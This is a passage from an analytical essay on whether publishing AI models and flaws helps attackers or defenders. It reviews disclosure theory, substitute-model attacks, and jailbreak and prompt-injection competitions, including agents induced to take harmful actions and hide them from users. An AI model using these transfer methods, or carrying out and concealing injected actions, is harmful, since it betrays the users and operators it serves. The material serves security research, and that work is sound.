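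Commercial interest is therefore a weak reason to reject the general argument, but a better reason to distrust a company's own judgement about how much it has to keep secret, since outsiders cannot check the details it withholds. They can look at how it behaves instead. The company could still show its system to an auditor under contract, or privately tell its rivals about a flaw they probably share, and it has more reason to do either if it is mainly worried about attackers than if it is mainly protecting its market.

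### Owners who never get the warning

Withholding can also keep the owners of similar systems from learning that they have a problem. In the earlier example, a firm's road-sign classifier shares a flaw with a competitor's. If the firm had kept its classifier private, the stranger could not have practised on it. But the competitor's product would still misread the same altered sign, and there would be one less way for anyone to discover the flaw before an attacker did.

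A developer might withhold a system but still warn others about attacks on it. The NCSC encourages companies to share what they learn from attacks, with sensitive details removed, and suggests submitting case studies to MITRE's catalogue. However, attackers also read these warnings. According to MITRE's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis*, an attacker who has picked a target will probably look up earlier work on the same class of model, including ready-made attack code.

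A warning is more useful to owners who can act on it. Lohn is pessimistic about repairs, comparing flaws in machine learning to hardware flaws, which are notoriously difficult to fix, and saying that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. An owner who cannot repair a model can still protect whatever depends on it, so the difficulty of repair favours silence less than it seems to. In Lohn's example, a car that misreads a stop sign may stop anyway if its laser detects crossing traffic, or if it has other information that intersections usually have stop signs. Owners are less likely to pay for such a backup if they have never heard of the flaw. Lohn recommends backups of this kind, along with human oversight, and does not ask researchers to publish less.

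If a company conceals which public model it has adapted, attackers have to guess, but so does a researcher who has found a flaw in that model and wants to warn everyone who uses it. The company can make up for this by following research on its base model. That won't help the owner of a system trained separately on similar data, who may not know that a paper about another company's classifier also describes their own.

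## The case for deciding by circumstances: who gains more from a publication

Armies hide the positions of their minefields, while cryptographers publish their algorithms and invite strangers to break them. Both groups have long experience with security, so it seems unlikely that either secrecy or openness is always safer.

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, describes a conflict between two clichés in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. To resolve the conflict, he proposed measuring two effects of disclosure separately. Disclosure may reveal to attackers a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A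 Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article, lists the four resulting cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

A paper about a flaw that many systems share probably helps both attackers, who learn what to attack, and owners, who learn what to repair. Supporters of publishing tend to argue as if every paper helped mainly owners, and supporters of withholding as if every paper helped mainly attackers.

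In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) used a pit covered by leaves to explain when hiding works. An intruder who comes down the path once may well fall in, but hiding the pit stops working if intruders can try again, learn from their failures and tell each other where it is. Attacks on mass-market software take little effort and are repeated, and Swire compared the attackers to video game players who post solutions online soon after a game comes out. He therefore expected secrecy to do little to protect such software.

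A public model gives attackers an advantage against a private system built like it, because they can try attacks on their own copy and fail as often as they like.

Swire also thought disclosure was most useful to defenders when a product has many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to install a defence. Owners of systems that resemble a public model are in much the same position, although a patch for the public model won't fix their own systems.

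Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog reply, objects that cryptographers prefer secrets that are easy to change, such as keys, to ones that are hard to change, such as algorithms, and have never opposed secrecy itself. By that standard, a model's design is a poor secret to rely on, because if it leaks, the owner may have to build a different model.

### When openness helps both sides equally

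In May 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson offered a proof, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that under certain assumptions openness makes no difference to security in the long run. He started from the fact that software testers find common bugs quickly and rare ones slowly.

Suppose a bug shows up *a* times per hour of testing on average, and the testers remove it once they find it. The chance that it survives *h* hours is e⁻ᵃʰ, so its average contribution to the failure rate after that time is *a* · e⁻ᵃʰ. Whatever the value of *a*, this is never more than about 0.37/*h*. The total for a large system with many bugs is roughly

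failure rate ≈ *K*/*h*,

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing only halves the failure rate.

Now suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But if the testers also had to work without the code, their *h* hours achieved only as much as *h*/λ hours would have done with it, and more bugs remain. The two effects cancel:

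failure rate ≈ (1/λ) × *K*/(*h*/λ) = *K*/*h*.

If λ is 5, a bug that took ten minutes to find takes 50 minutes, for both testers and attackers. Ten thousand hours of testing still produce a system that runs for about ten thousand hours between failures.

Anderson's later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, lists the conditions the proof requires. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and identically distributed, people must find them at random, and the owner must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson did not think real systems meet these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. In practice, sales of mobile phone spectrum raised huge sums in Britain and Denmark and very little in the Netherlands. Such a theorem is useful because it directs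 attention to whatever makes the outcomes differ.

Publishing a machine learning system can help attackers and defenders unequally, because owners often cannot fix a flaw as soon as they hear of it, and because similar models tend to have the same flaws, so the flaws are not independent. Anderson warned that related bugs can make a technology brittle. For about twenty years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry examined the processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

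Anderson's calculation also concerns a single system. Suppose attackers can practise on a public model, while the owner of a similar private system tests only that system, from the outside. The owner's *h* hours of testing still count as *h*/λ, but the attackers now search at full speed. For flaws that the two systems share, the failure rate becomes *K*/(*h*/λ), or λ*K*/*h*, which is λ times the balanced rate. The owner can restore the balance by studying the public model too, but must first realise that it is relevant.

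Rare bugs favour attackers even without a public model. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about a thousand hours to find any one of them, but a defender who spends a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found the same bug.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued, as Anderson reports, that if bugs are unrelated, fixing one barely improves the software, while announcing it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides some evidence for the second point. It found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and further than limited disclosure did. Rescorla's argument is weaker for flaws that many models share, since one good warning could lead to many repairs.

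### Which attackers gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, broke the question into factors that a researcher could check before publishing. They were responding to the dispute over OpenAI's decision to release its GPT-2 language model in stages. The first factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. If so, publication adds less to the danger.

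Researchers often add that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish, because every group could use the same excuse. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide.

The next factor is whether attackers can use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment and years of experience. Attackers can also use some defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detector's design to learn how to avoid it.

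Together, these two factors mean that attackers of middling ability gain the most from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The most capable attackers would have made the discovery without help, and the least capable cannot apply it. The zone extends to more capable attackers if only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, and to less capable ones if the publication includes a tool that anyone can run.

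Each part of a publication helps different people. A new idea is most useful to skilled attackers who had not quite reached it. Code is more useful to less skilled attackers, because an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford to train the model. They also expose similar systems to attackers who can run a known method on a downloaded model but could not have built a good substitute for their target.

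*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns part of this framework into a mathematical model. It covers the release of an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, but who already has a substitute matters there too. Sophisticated adversaries might steal the weights or use a comparable foreign model, while defenders often have less money. With Commey's illustrative figures, adversaries would wait an average of about 1.05 years for an adequate substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack one, so withholding the model would have delayed defenders more.

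That does not settle the matter in favour of release, because opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance of getting a substitute. If they can use the model at all, they gain nearly its full benefit. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | 31.3% |
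| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Controlled access came out best 7.7% of the time when the assumptions varied over a narrow range and 32.3% of the time when they varied over a wide one. Commey says these shares are not probabilities. The model supports the claim that no policy is always best more strongly than it supports any particular policy.

A developer cannot exclude one group of attackers from an open release, even after working out that the group would gain too much from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers may need to set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones, because open weights reach every tier of user at once. It adds that threats found by the community might later justify raising the limit.

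Developers also have to decide which attackers they are worried about, and many have not said publicly which ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined twelve developers' safety policies on weapons of mass destruction and hacking. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published nothing of this kind.

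Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A study of exposure would also need to include how closely the best substitute the attacker can obtain resembles the target.

### Which defenders gain

Defenders gain little from a publication if they already knew about the problem or cannot apply what they learn. In other cases, Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

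Ordinary software does well on the last two, as Seger and colleagues also argued. Research on making biological viruses can do badly, since there may be no vaccine. For example, decades of work have not produced one for HIV.

Locks are another bad case for disclosure. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key of a large building from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that no simple measure short of giving up master keys would completely prevent the attack. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where disclosure is normal, but locks can't be fixed with a software update.

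This is the example in the paper that most resembles exposure. Many separate owners had adopted the flawed design, and each had to hear about the flaw, understand it and pay to replace something useful.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people normally recognise each other by voice. Detecting such fakes might require surveillance of calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. Publication might also teach little to defenders at large technology companies, which employ many researchers and might have discovered the relevant insight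 anyway.

Most of this is about misuse and applies only partly to exposure. A road-sign classifier that misreads an altered sign has a technical flaw, and fixing it doesn't require changing how society works. How hard the flaw is to fix depends on another item on Shevlane and Dafoe's list, whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or would disappear after a superficial change. Retraining a classifier is harder than changing a line of code, but much easier than persuading everyone to stop trusting voices.

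Their point about large companies may even support the opposite conclusion. The owner of a similar system could be a small firm with no research staff. Such a firm would never have found the flaw itself, so it has more to learn from a paper, provided it hears of one.

The framework also leaves out benefits outside security, such as scientific progress or holding laboratories to account. Shevlane and Dafoe say these benefits could outweigh a loss of security, so a researcher who used only their list would publish too little.

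### What a release adds to existing risks

A publication may add little to what attackers already have, even if it looks dangerous when judged alone. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made this comparison the basis of its 2024 report on open weights. The report's chapter on method, *Background*, defines marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies.

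A risk must meet three conditions to count. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models. And future releases must add to the risk from models already available, because nobody can take those back.

The last condition conflicts with the advice of Shevlane and Dafoe, who tell researchers to ignore the fact that similar work is already public. NTIA treats that work as part of the baseline. If every developer justifies a release by pointing to the previous one, a series of small steps can add up to a large risk that nobody weighed. But the field may withhold things that attackers have had for years if developers ignore earlier releases. NTIA adds that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

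NTIA's *Public Safety*, another chapter of the report, covers exposure as well as misuse, because open and proprietary models can share properties. The exposure a release adds depends on how much closer it brings attackers to systems they could not practise on before. A tenth public model of the same kind may add almost nothing, but releasing a model that many companies have already adapted privately could add a great deal, even if it is no more capable than the nine already public.

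Applying the test is difficult. NTIA observes that researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive too late. Zhang adds that people need to agree on a baseline before they can compare results, and they often don't agree on one. The report's second condition excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights), and a road-sign classifier would normally be far smaller. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the evidence and keep the option of restricting some weights later.

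### A worked illustration

Invented numbers can show how these factors combine. Suppose a developer has a system with a flaw, and *n* similar systems belong to other owners. Let *q* be the chance that attackers hold the flaw, meaning that they know it and can use it. Let *r* be the chance that the developer repairs its own system, and *s* the chance that the owner of a similar system repairs theirs. The transfer rate *t* is the share of successful attacks on the first system that also succeed on a similar one. If each successfully attacked system counts as one unit of harm, then

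expected harm = *q*(1 − *r*) + *n* · *t* · *q*(1 − *s*).

The first term is the harm to the developer's own system, and the second is the harm to the others. With four similar systems and a transfer rate of one half, *n* · *t* = 2.

| | *q* | *r* | *s* | Own system | Similar systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Published, similar systems often unrepaired | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.945 |
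| Published, similar systems mostly repaired | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.405 |

Publication makes attackers much more likely to know about the flaw, but it also makes repairs more likely. The two choices are equally harmful when 0.045 + 1.8(1 − *s*) = 0.54, which gives *s* = 0.725. With these numbers, publishing is safer if the owners of similar systems repair the flaw more than 72.5% of the time, and withholding is safer if they repair it less often. The developer cannot make up for other owners' failures by repairing its own system better. With *s* at 0.5, a perfect repair of its own system would reduce the total harm only from 0.945 to 0.9.

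Publishing would be safer even with *s* at 0.5 if attackers had more than a 35% chance of knowing about the flaw without publication, instead of 20%, or if fewer than one attack in eight carried over to the similar systems. If *s* is 0.8, publishing is safer by 0.135 regardless of the number of similar systems or the transfer rate.

In both published cases, the developer's expected harm falls from 0.18 to 0.045, while that of the other owners may rise from 0.36 to 0.9. A developer that considered only its own customers would therefore publish every time, at least on security grounds.

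The formula gives every harm the same weight, although a misread stop sign is worse than a missed spam email. It leaves out the wider benefits of publishing, lessons that prevent flaws in later systems, and owners who cannot repair a model but can add a backup. It also uses an average, which does not show that one attack could hit all four similar systems on the same day. Finally, it does not account for time, so a flaw that an owner repairs after a year counts as repaired even if attackers used it for eleven months.

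## Do attacks developed on public systems work on private ones?

The worked illustration used an assumed figure of 50% for the share of successful attacks that also work on similar systems. In experiments, this share has ranged from 0% to more than 90%, depending on which two systems researchers compare, which one the attacker used to develop the attack, and what counts as a success.

### The transfer rate

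The transfer rate, or the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeed on another, can depend on the direction. Suppose researchers write 1,000 attacks and try each one on two chatbots, A and B. If 100 attacks work on A, 20 work on B and 16 work on both, then

transfer rate from A to B = 16/100 = 16%

transfer rate from B to A = 16/20 = 80%

Both figures come from the same 16 attacks, which work on both systems. The rates differ because 100 attacks work on A and only 20 work on B. Of the attacks somebody finds by practising on A, 84 fail on B, whereas only 4 of those found by practising on B fail on A.

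Only 2% of all the attacks work on B, so if the two chatbots had unrelated weaknesses, about 2% of the attacks that work on A would also work on B. The actual rate is eight times as high. In the other direction, the rate expected by chance is 10%, and the actual rate is again eight times as high. The two rates differ because more of the attacks work on A than on B. Both are well above chance, which suggests that the chatbots share a weakness.

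Real attackers rarely start from a common list of attacks. They adapt their attacks to each model and may use stronger methods on one than on another, which can also make the two rates unequal.

### Substitutes for image classifiers

A substitute is useful because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. It only has to fail on enough of the same altered inputs as the target, so it can be an imperfect copy or even a different kind of model.

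Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested how well attacks developed on one kind of model work on other kinds. They trained classifiers to read handwritten digits using five techniques, including neural networks and decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. They then altered digits to fool each classifier and tested the others on them. The decision tree mislabelled at least 47% of the altered digits, whichever classifier they were made to fool, while the neural network never mislabelled more than 38%.

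Attacks carried over better from the neural network to the decision tree than the other way round. This may be partly because the attack on decision trees was weaker, changing the digits by only about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for most of the other attacks.

The best-known part of the work tested Amazon and Google services that automatically trained a classifier on a customer's data. The researchers uploaded handwritten digits to each service and attacked the resulting classifier as if it belonged to someone else. They sent each classifier 800 queries, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and used the substitute to prepare altered digits. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the altered digits, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

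These figures are historically important, but they overstate the danger to a typical product. The researchers had supplied the training data, and the digits were small black-and-white pictures. Each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range, about ten times the limit in Athalye and colleagues' tests of adversarial training. Amazon's documentation also revealed that its service used logistic regression, a simple technique that had proved especially easy to attack. The most successful substitute used the same technique.

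The percentages are not quite transfer rates either, because Papernot and colleagues counted all the altered digits, including any that had failed to fool the substitute. These classifiers also mislabeled about 8% of unaltered digits.

Even so, hiding the weights and the design had given the two classifiers very little protection. The researchers also tried an obvious repair, adding altered digits to the training data and having Google's service train a new classifier. But they needed only a new substitute to reach a misclassification rate of 94.2%.

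The attack did require 800 queries, which a suitable public model would make unnecessary.

### A spam filter in use

The 2019 Proofpoint case mentioned earlier involved an email filter that businesses relied on. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could train a copycat model on these scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers then got malicious emails past the live system.

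Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw low in severity, with a score of 3.7. The company explained that the copied component looked for spam, not viruses or other malware, and that the product did not use the component's score directly to block anything. Most customers also had a newer component that updated itself in real time and separately for each recipient, so an attacker's copy of it would soon be out of date.

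Proofpoint had an obvious reason to play down the flaw, but its reply mostly describes the protection around the copied component and does not deny that the copying worked. None of the three accounts gives the number of emails tried, so we can't calculate a transfer rate to compare with other experiments. The case is good evidence that practicing on a substitute can help an attacker against a real product, but weaker evidence about the effects of publication, because the substitute was built from leaked scores rather than a public model.

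### Two competitions on AI agents

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found that jailbreaks calculated on small open language models succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

Newer and broader evidence comes from two public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. In both, people tried to make AI agents misbehave, and the organisers then tested whether attacks on one model worked on others.

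*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) describes the contest mentioned earlier, in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 anonymous models. It ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with a prize fund of $171,800. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and the organisers placed them in 44 simulated jobs with tools and rules.

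Participants had to make an agent break its rules by leaking confidential information, adopting a forbidden goal, producing prohibited content or taking a prohibited action. They could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, and human experts could settle appeals. Hidden instructions had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation.

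When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, they found three patterns:

- Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too.
- Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses.
- The least resistant models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were broadly vulnerable to attacks developed on other models.

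Attacks that worked on OpenAI's o3 were among the most likely to work on other models. But o3 was added to the contest late, after participants had practised on the others, so they may have tried attacks on it that they knew worked on those models.

The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of jobs with one attack per job, and most approached 100% with ten. An attacker could therefore succeed against a new private model by reusing old attacks unchanged. However, Google and OpenAI had entered other models in the contest, and related models often share weaknesses.

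*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on the other competition in March 2026. That competition concerned only prompt injection and had a prize fund of $40,000. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

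The rules were stricter than in 2025. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. A participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user a reply that did not reveal it. For example, an email assistant might mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

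The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, once each, on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on.

| Model on which participants developed the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
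| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The last row is the most relevant to publication because Alibaba's Qwen3 VL is an open-weight model. Attacks developed on it almost never worked on the two most resistant private models, but they often worked on weaker ones.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses. That may be right, but some of the asymmetry follows from the difference in how often attacks succeeded on the two chatbots. The attack success rate was 17 times as high on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. If participants had tried the same attacks on both, the transfer rate from Opus to Gemini would have been 17 times the rate in the other direction, whatever the cause.

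The rates from Opus were too high for arithmetic to explain. Even the lowest, 44%, was about five times the success rate on the most vulnerable model in the competition. Skilled participants probably account for part of this, since they could adapt what worked on one model for use on another. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts.

The range of 44% to 81% is also based on only 44 attacks. If these were independent, a measured rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. They were probably not all independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

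Many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they came from. Repeat success rates for the Claude and GPT models were at least 50%, but well below 100%. If an attack works 50% of the time on its original model and 44% of the time on another, it is only slightly less effective on the second, although a transfer rate of 44% sounds as if it has lost more than half its effectiveness. A fairer comparison would run each attack many times on both models.

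Neither competition quite matches the situation of an attacker with a public model. Participants worked through an interface and did not use any model's weights. In 2026 they could also see the agent's conversation beforehand, which a real attacker usually can't, and the organisers asked companies to turn off separate filters. The results are therefore better evidence about the models than about the products companies build around them.

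### Attacks that did not carry over

The strongest evidence that attacks do not carry over to other systems comes from vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) expected image attacks to carry over, because attacks on image classifiers and text jailbreaks had. They studied more than 40 open models and used the weights to calculate images that would make a model answer many different harmful requests.

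The researchers calculated pictures on each of 30 models, one model at a time. A picture always worked on the model used to calculate it, but had little or no effect on the others. It failed even when two models shared the component that processes images or the one that produces text. The researchers then calculated each picture on eight models at once, hoping it would work more widely, but it worked only on those eight.

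The models tested had started out identical and differed only slightly in their later training, which made the task easier. A separate language model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. The score was about 87.5% on the model used to calculate the picture. On versions trained with additional data, the picture raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

The effect also faded as a single model continued to train. Researchers calculated a picture after the model had made one pass through its training data. After three passes, the picture produced a score of about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

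Attacks developed against eight close relatives of a target at once got strong results, but they failed on one target whose developers had trained it in two stages instead of one.

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable image attacks despite serious efforts, though they do not claim that such attacks are impossible. All their targets were open models, so the experiment does not directly measure the risk to private products. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that an attack calculated from public weights will work on similar systems. In the competitions, the attacks that carried over were mostly text written by people, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues tested patterns of pixels fitted closely to particular weights.

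*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture, calculated on one small open model, that also worked on several others. But it raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% without the picture to 20% with it.

### How judging can inflate the rate

A success rate of 26% on GPT-5 is less alarming when compared with the results without the picture. Some requests in a test may be mild enough for a model to answer anyway, and some answers may look more harmful than they are. Researchers need to subtract the success rate without the picture to measure how much the attack adds.

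Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. A misread digit is easy to count, but a language model can agree to a harmful request and then write something useless. Early studies often counted any answer that did not begin with a standard refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that existing evaluation methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make its answers less competent.

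Most researchers now use automated judges to decide whether an attack worked, because experts cannot read thousands of answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these judges with human verdicts on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer deals with each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse.

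One of them, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, agreed with the human verdicts on 85.5% of 330 answers. People had counted only 73 of those answers as successful jailbreaks. The published percentages imply that the judge counted about 85, of which about 30 were wrong, and that it missed about 18 real successes. Because many of these errors cancelled out, the overall success rate would be 26% by the judge's count, close to the 22% by the human count.

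They cancel less when real successes are rare. Let *p* be the true success rate and *f* the share of failed attacks that a judge wrongly counts as successes. If the judge recognises every real success, then

measured rate = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If a lenient judge wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes (*f* = 10%), a true success rate of 60% is measured as 64%, but a true rate of 1% is measured as 10.9%. Lenient judging therefore inflates the measured rate most when an attack rarely works on the private model, and it can make a strong private model appear to share a public model's weakness.

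The measured transfer rate can also be too low. If a judge wrongly counts failed attacks on the public model as successes, researchers will try those attacks on the private model, where most will fail too.

Mu tested only answers in English, and each set came from researchers who had also designed one of the judges. But JADES did best on both sets, including the one from the designers of a rival judge.

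An attack success rate depends on whether successes are divided by attempts or by user sessions. The 2025 competition had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions. The 2026 competition divided by attempts, so comparing its average with the 12.7% would not show whether agents had become safer.

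### Strong and weak public systems

Both competitions suggest that the danger to private systems depends on how hard the public system is to attack. An attack that beats a resistant public system will probably work on many weaker private ones. If the public system is weak, the attack may still work on equally weak private systems, but its success is weaker evidence that strong ones are vulnerable.

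The share of attacks that carry over could change a decision about whether to publish. In the earlier illustration, which used invented figures, publishing was safer only if fewer than one attack in eight carried over when half of the owners of similar systems repaired the flaw. If 1% carry over, as from Qwen3 VL to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the expected harm is 0.063 with publication and 0.187 without it. If 44% carry over, the lowest rate for attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.5, the expected harm is 0.837 with publication and 0.497 without it.

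This means that when developers make their open models harder to attack, they protect the people who use those models, but each attack that still works is likely to be more useful against other developers' models. Attackers will, however, find fewer attacks that work. About 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 produced roughly 60 successes, compared with roughly 1,700 from 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

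A model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak relationship, which could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi.

The most resistant model in the 2026 competition was private, and the open-weight models were generally among the more vulnerable. None of these contests has tested how well attacks developed on an open-weight model as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 carry over to other models. Such attacks would probably work on weaker models in much the same way as attacks developed on a private model, since participants attacked both kinds through the same interface. It is harder to predict whether attacks calculated from the open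 model's weights would carry over, given the failures with images.

The organisers of the 2026 competition decided which attacks to release by checking whether they transferred to closed models. They published 95 that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models, and gave the full collection only to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They did not check private products built on Qwen3 VL, which are the most likely to share its weaknesses.

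## How similar two systems must be for a weakness to be shared

In the two agent competitions, related models were often vulnerable to the same attacks, but some attacks also worked on models from rival developers. Two systems can therefore share a weakness without sharing any code or weights. How similar they must be depends on the kind of attack, how fragile the target is, and how similarity is defined.

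### Features that predict well but break easily

Developers train an image classifier to give correct labels, and it can use any pattern in the images that helps. A person recognises a cat by its ears and tail, but photographs of cats may also contain faint patterns, unnoticed by people, that correlate with the label "cat". The classifier will learn those too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples exploit such patterns, and that attacks carry over between separately trained models because the models learn the same ones.

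Suppose a feature *f* turns a picture *x* into a number, and *y* is +1 if the picture shows a cat and −1 if it doesn't. The feature is useful if

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] > 0,

which means that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for everything else. It is also robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change *δ* that an attacker could make:

E[ min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] > 0.

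A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to see.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry information by building a training set in which every label looked wrong. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until a standard classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing among the ten possible labels. In a harder version, they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still got 43.7% right, which it could only have learned to do from the fragile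 features.

The researchers then used a common classifier, ResNet-50, to make a set of this sort, and trained five kinds of network on it. The kinds that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five is a small number, but the result fits the idea that attacks carry over through shared fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not use these features. Those examples did not carry over to other models, and a classifier could not learn anything useful from them.

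If this explanation is right, the weakness comes largely from the data. Two firms that collect their own photographs of road signs and choose different architectures may still build classifiers that share a flaw, because the same faint patterns occur in both collections. Keeping its architecture secret would then protect a firm less than it might hope.

### Models that respond in similar directions

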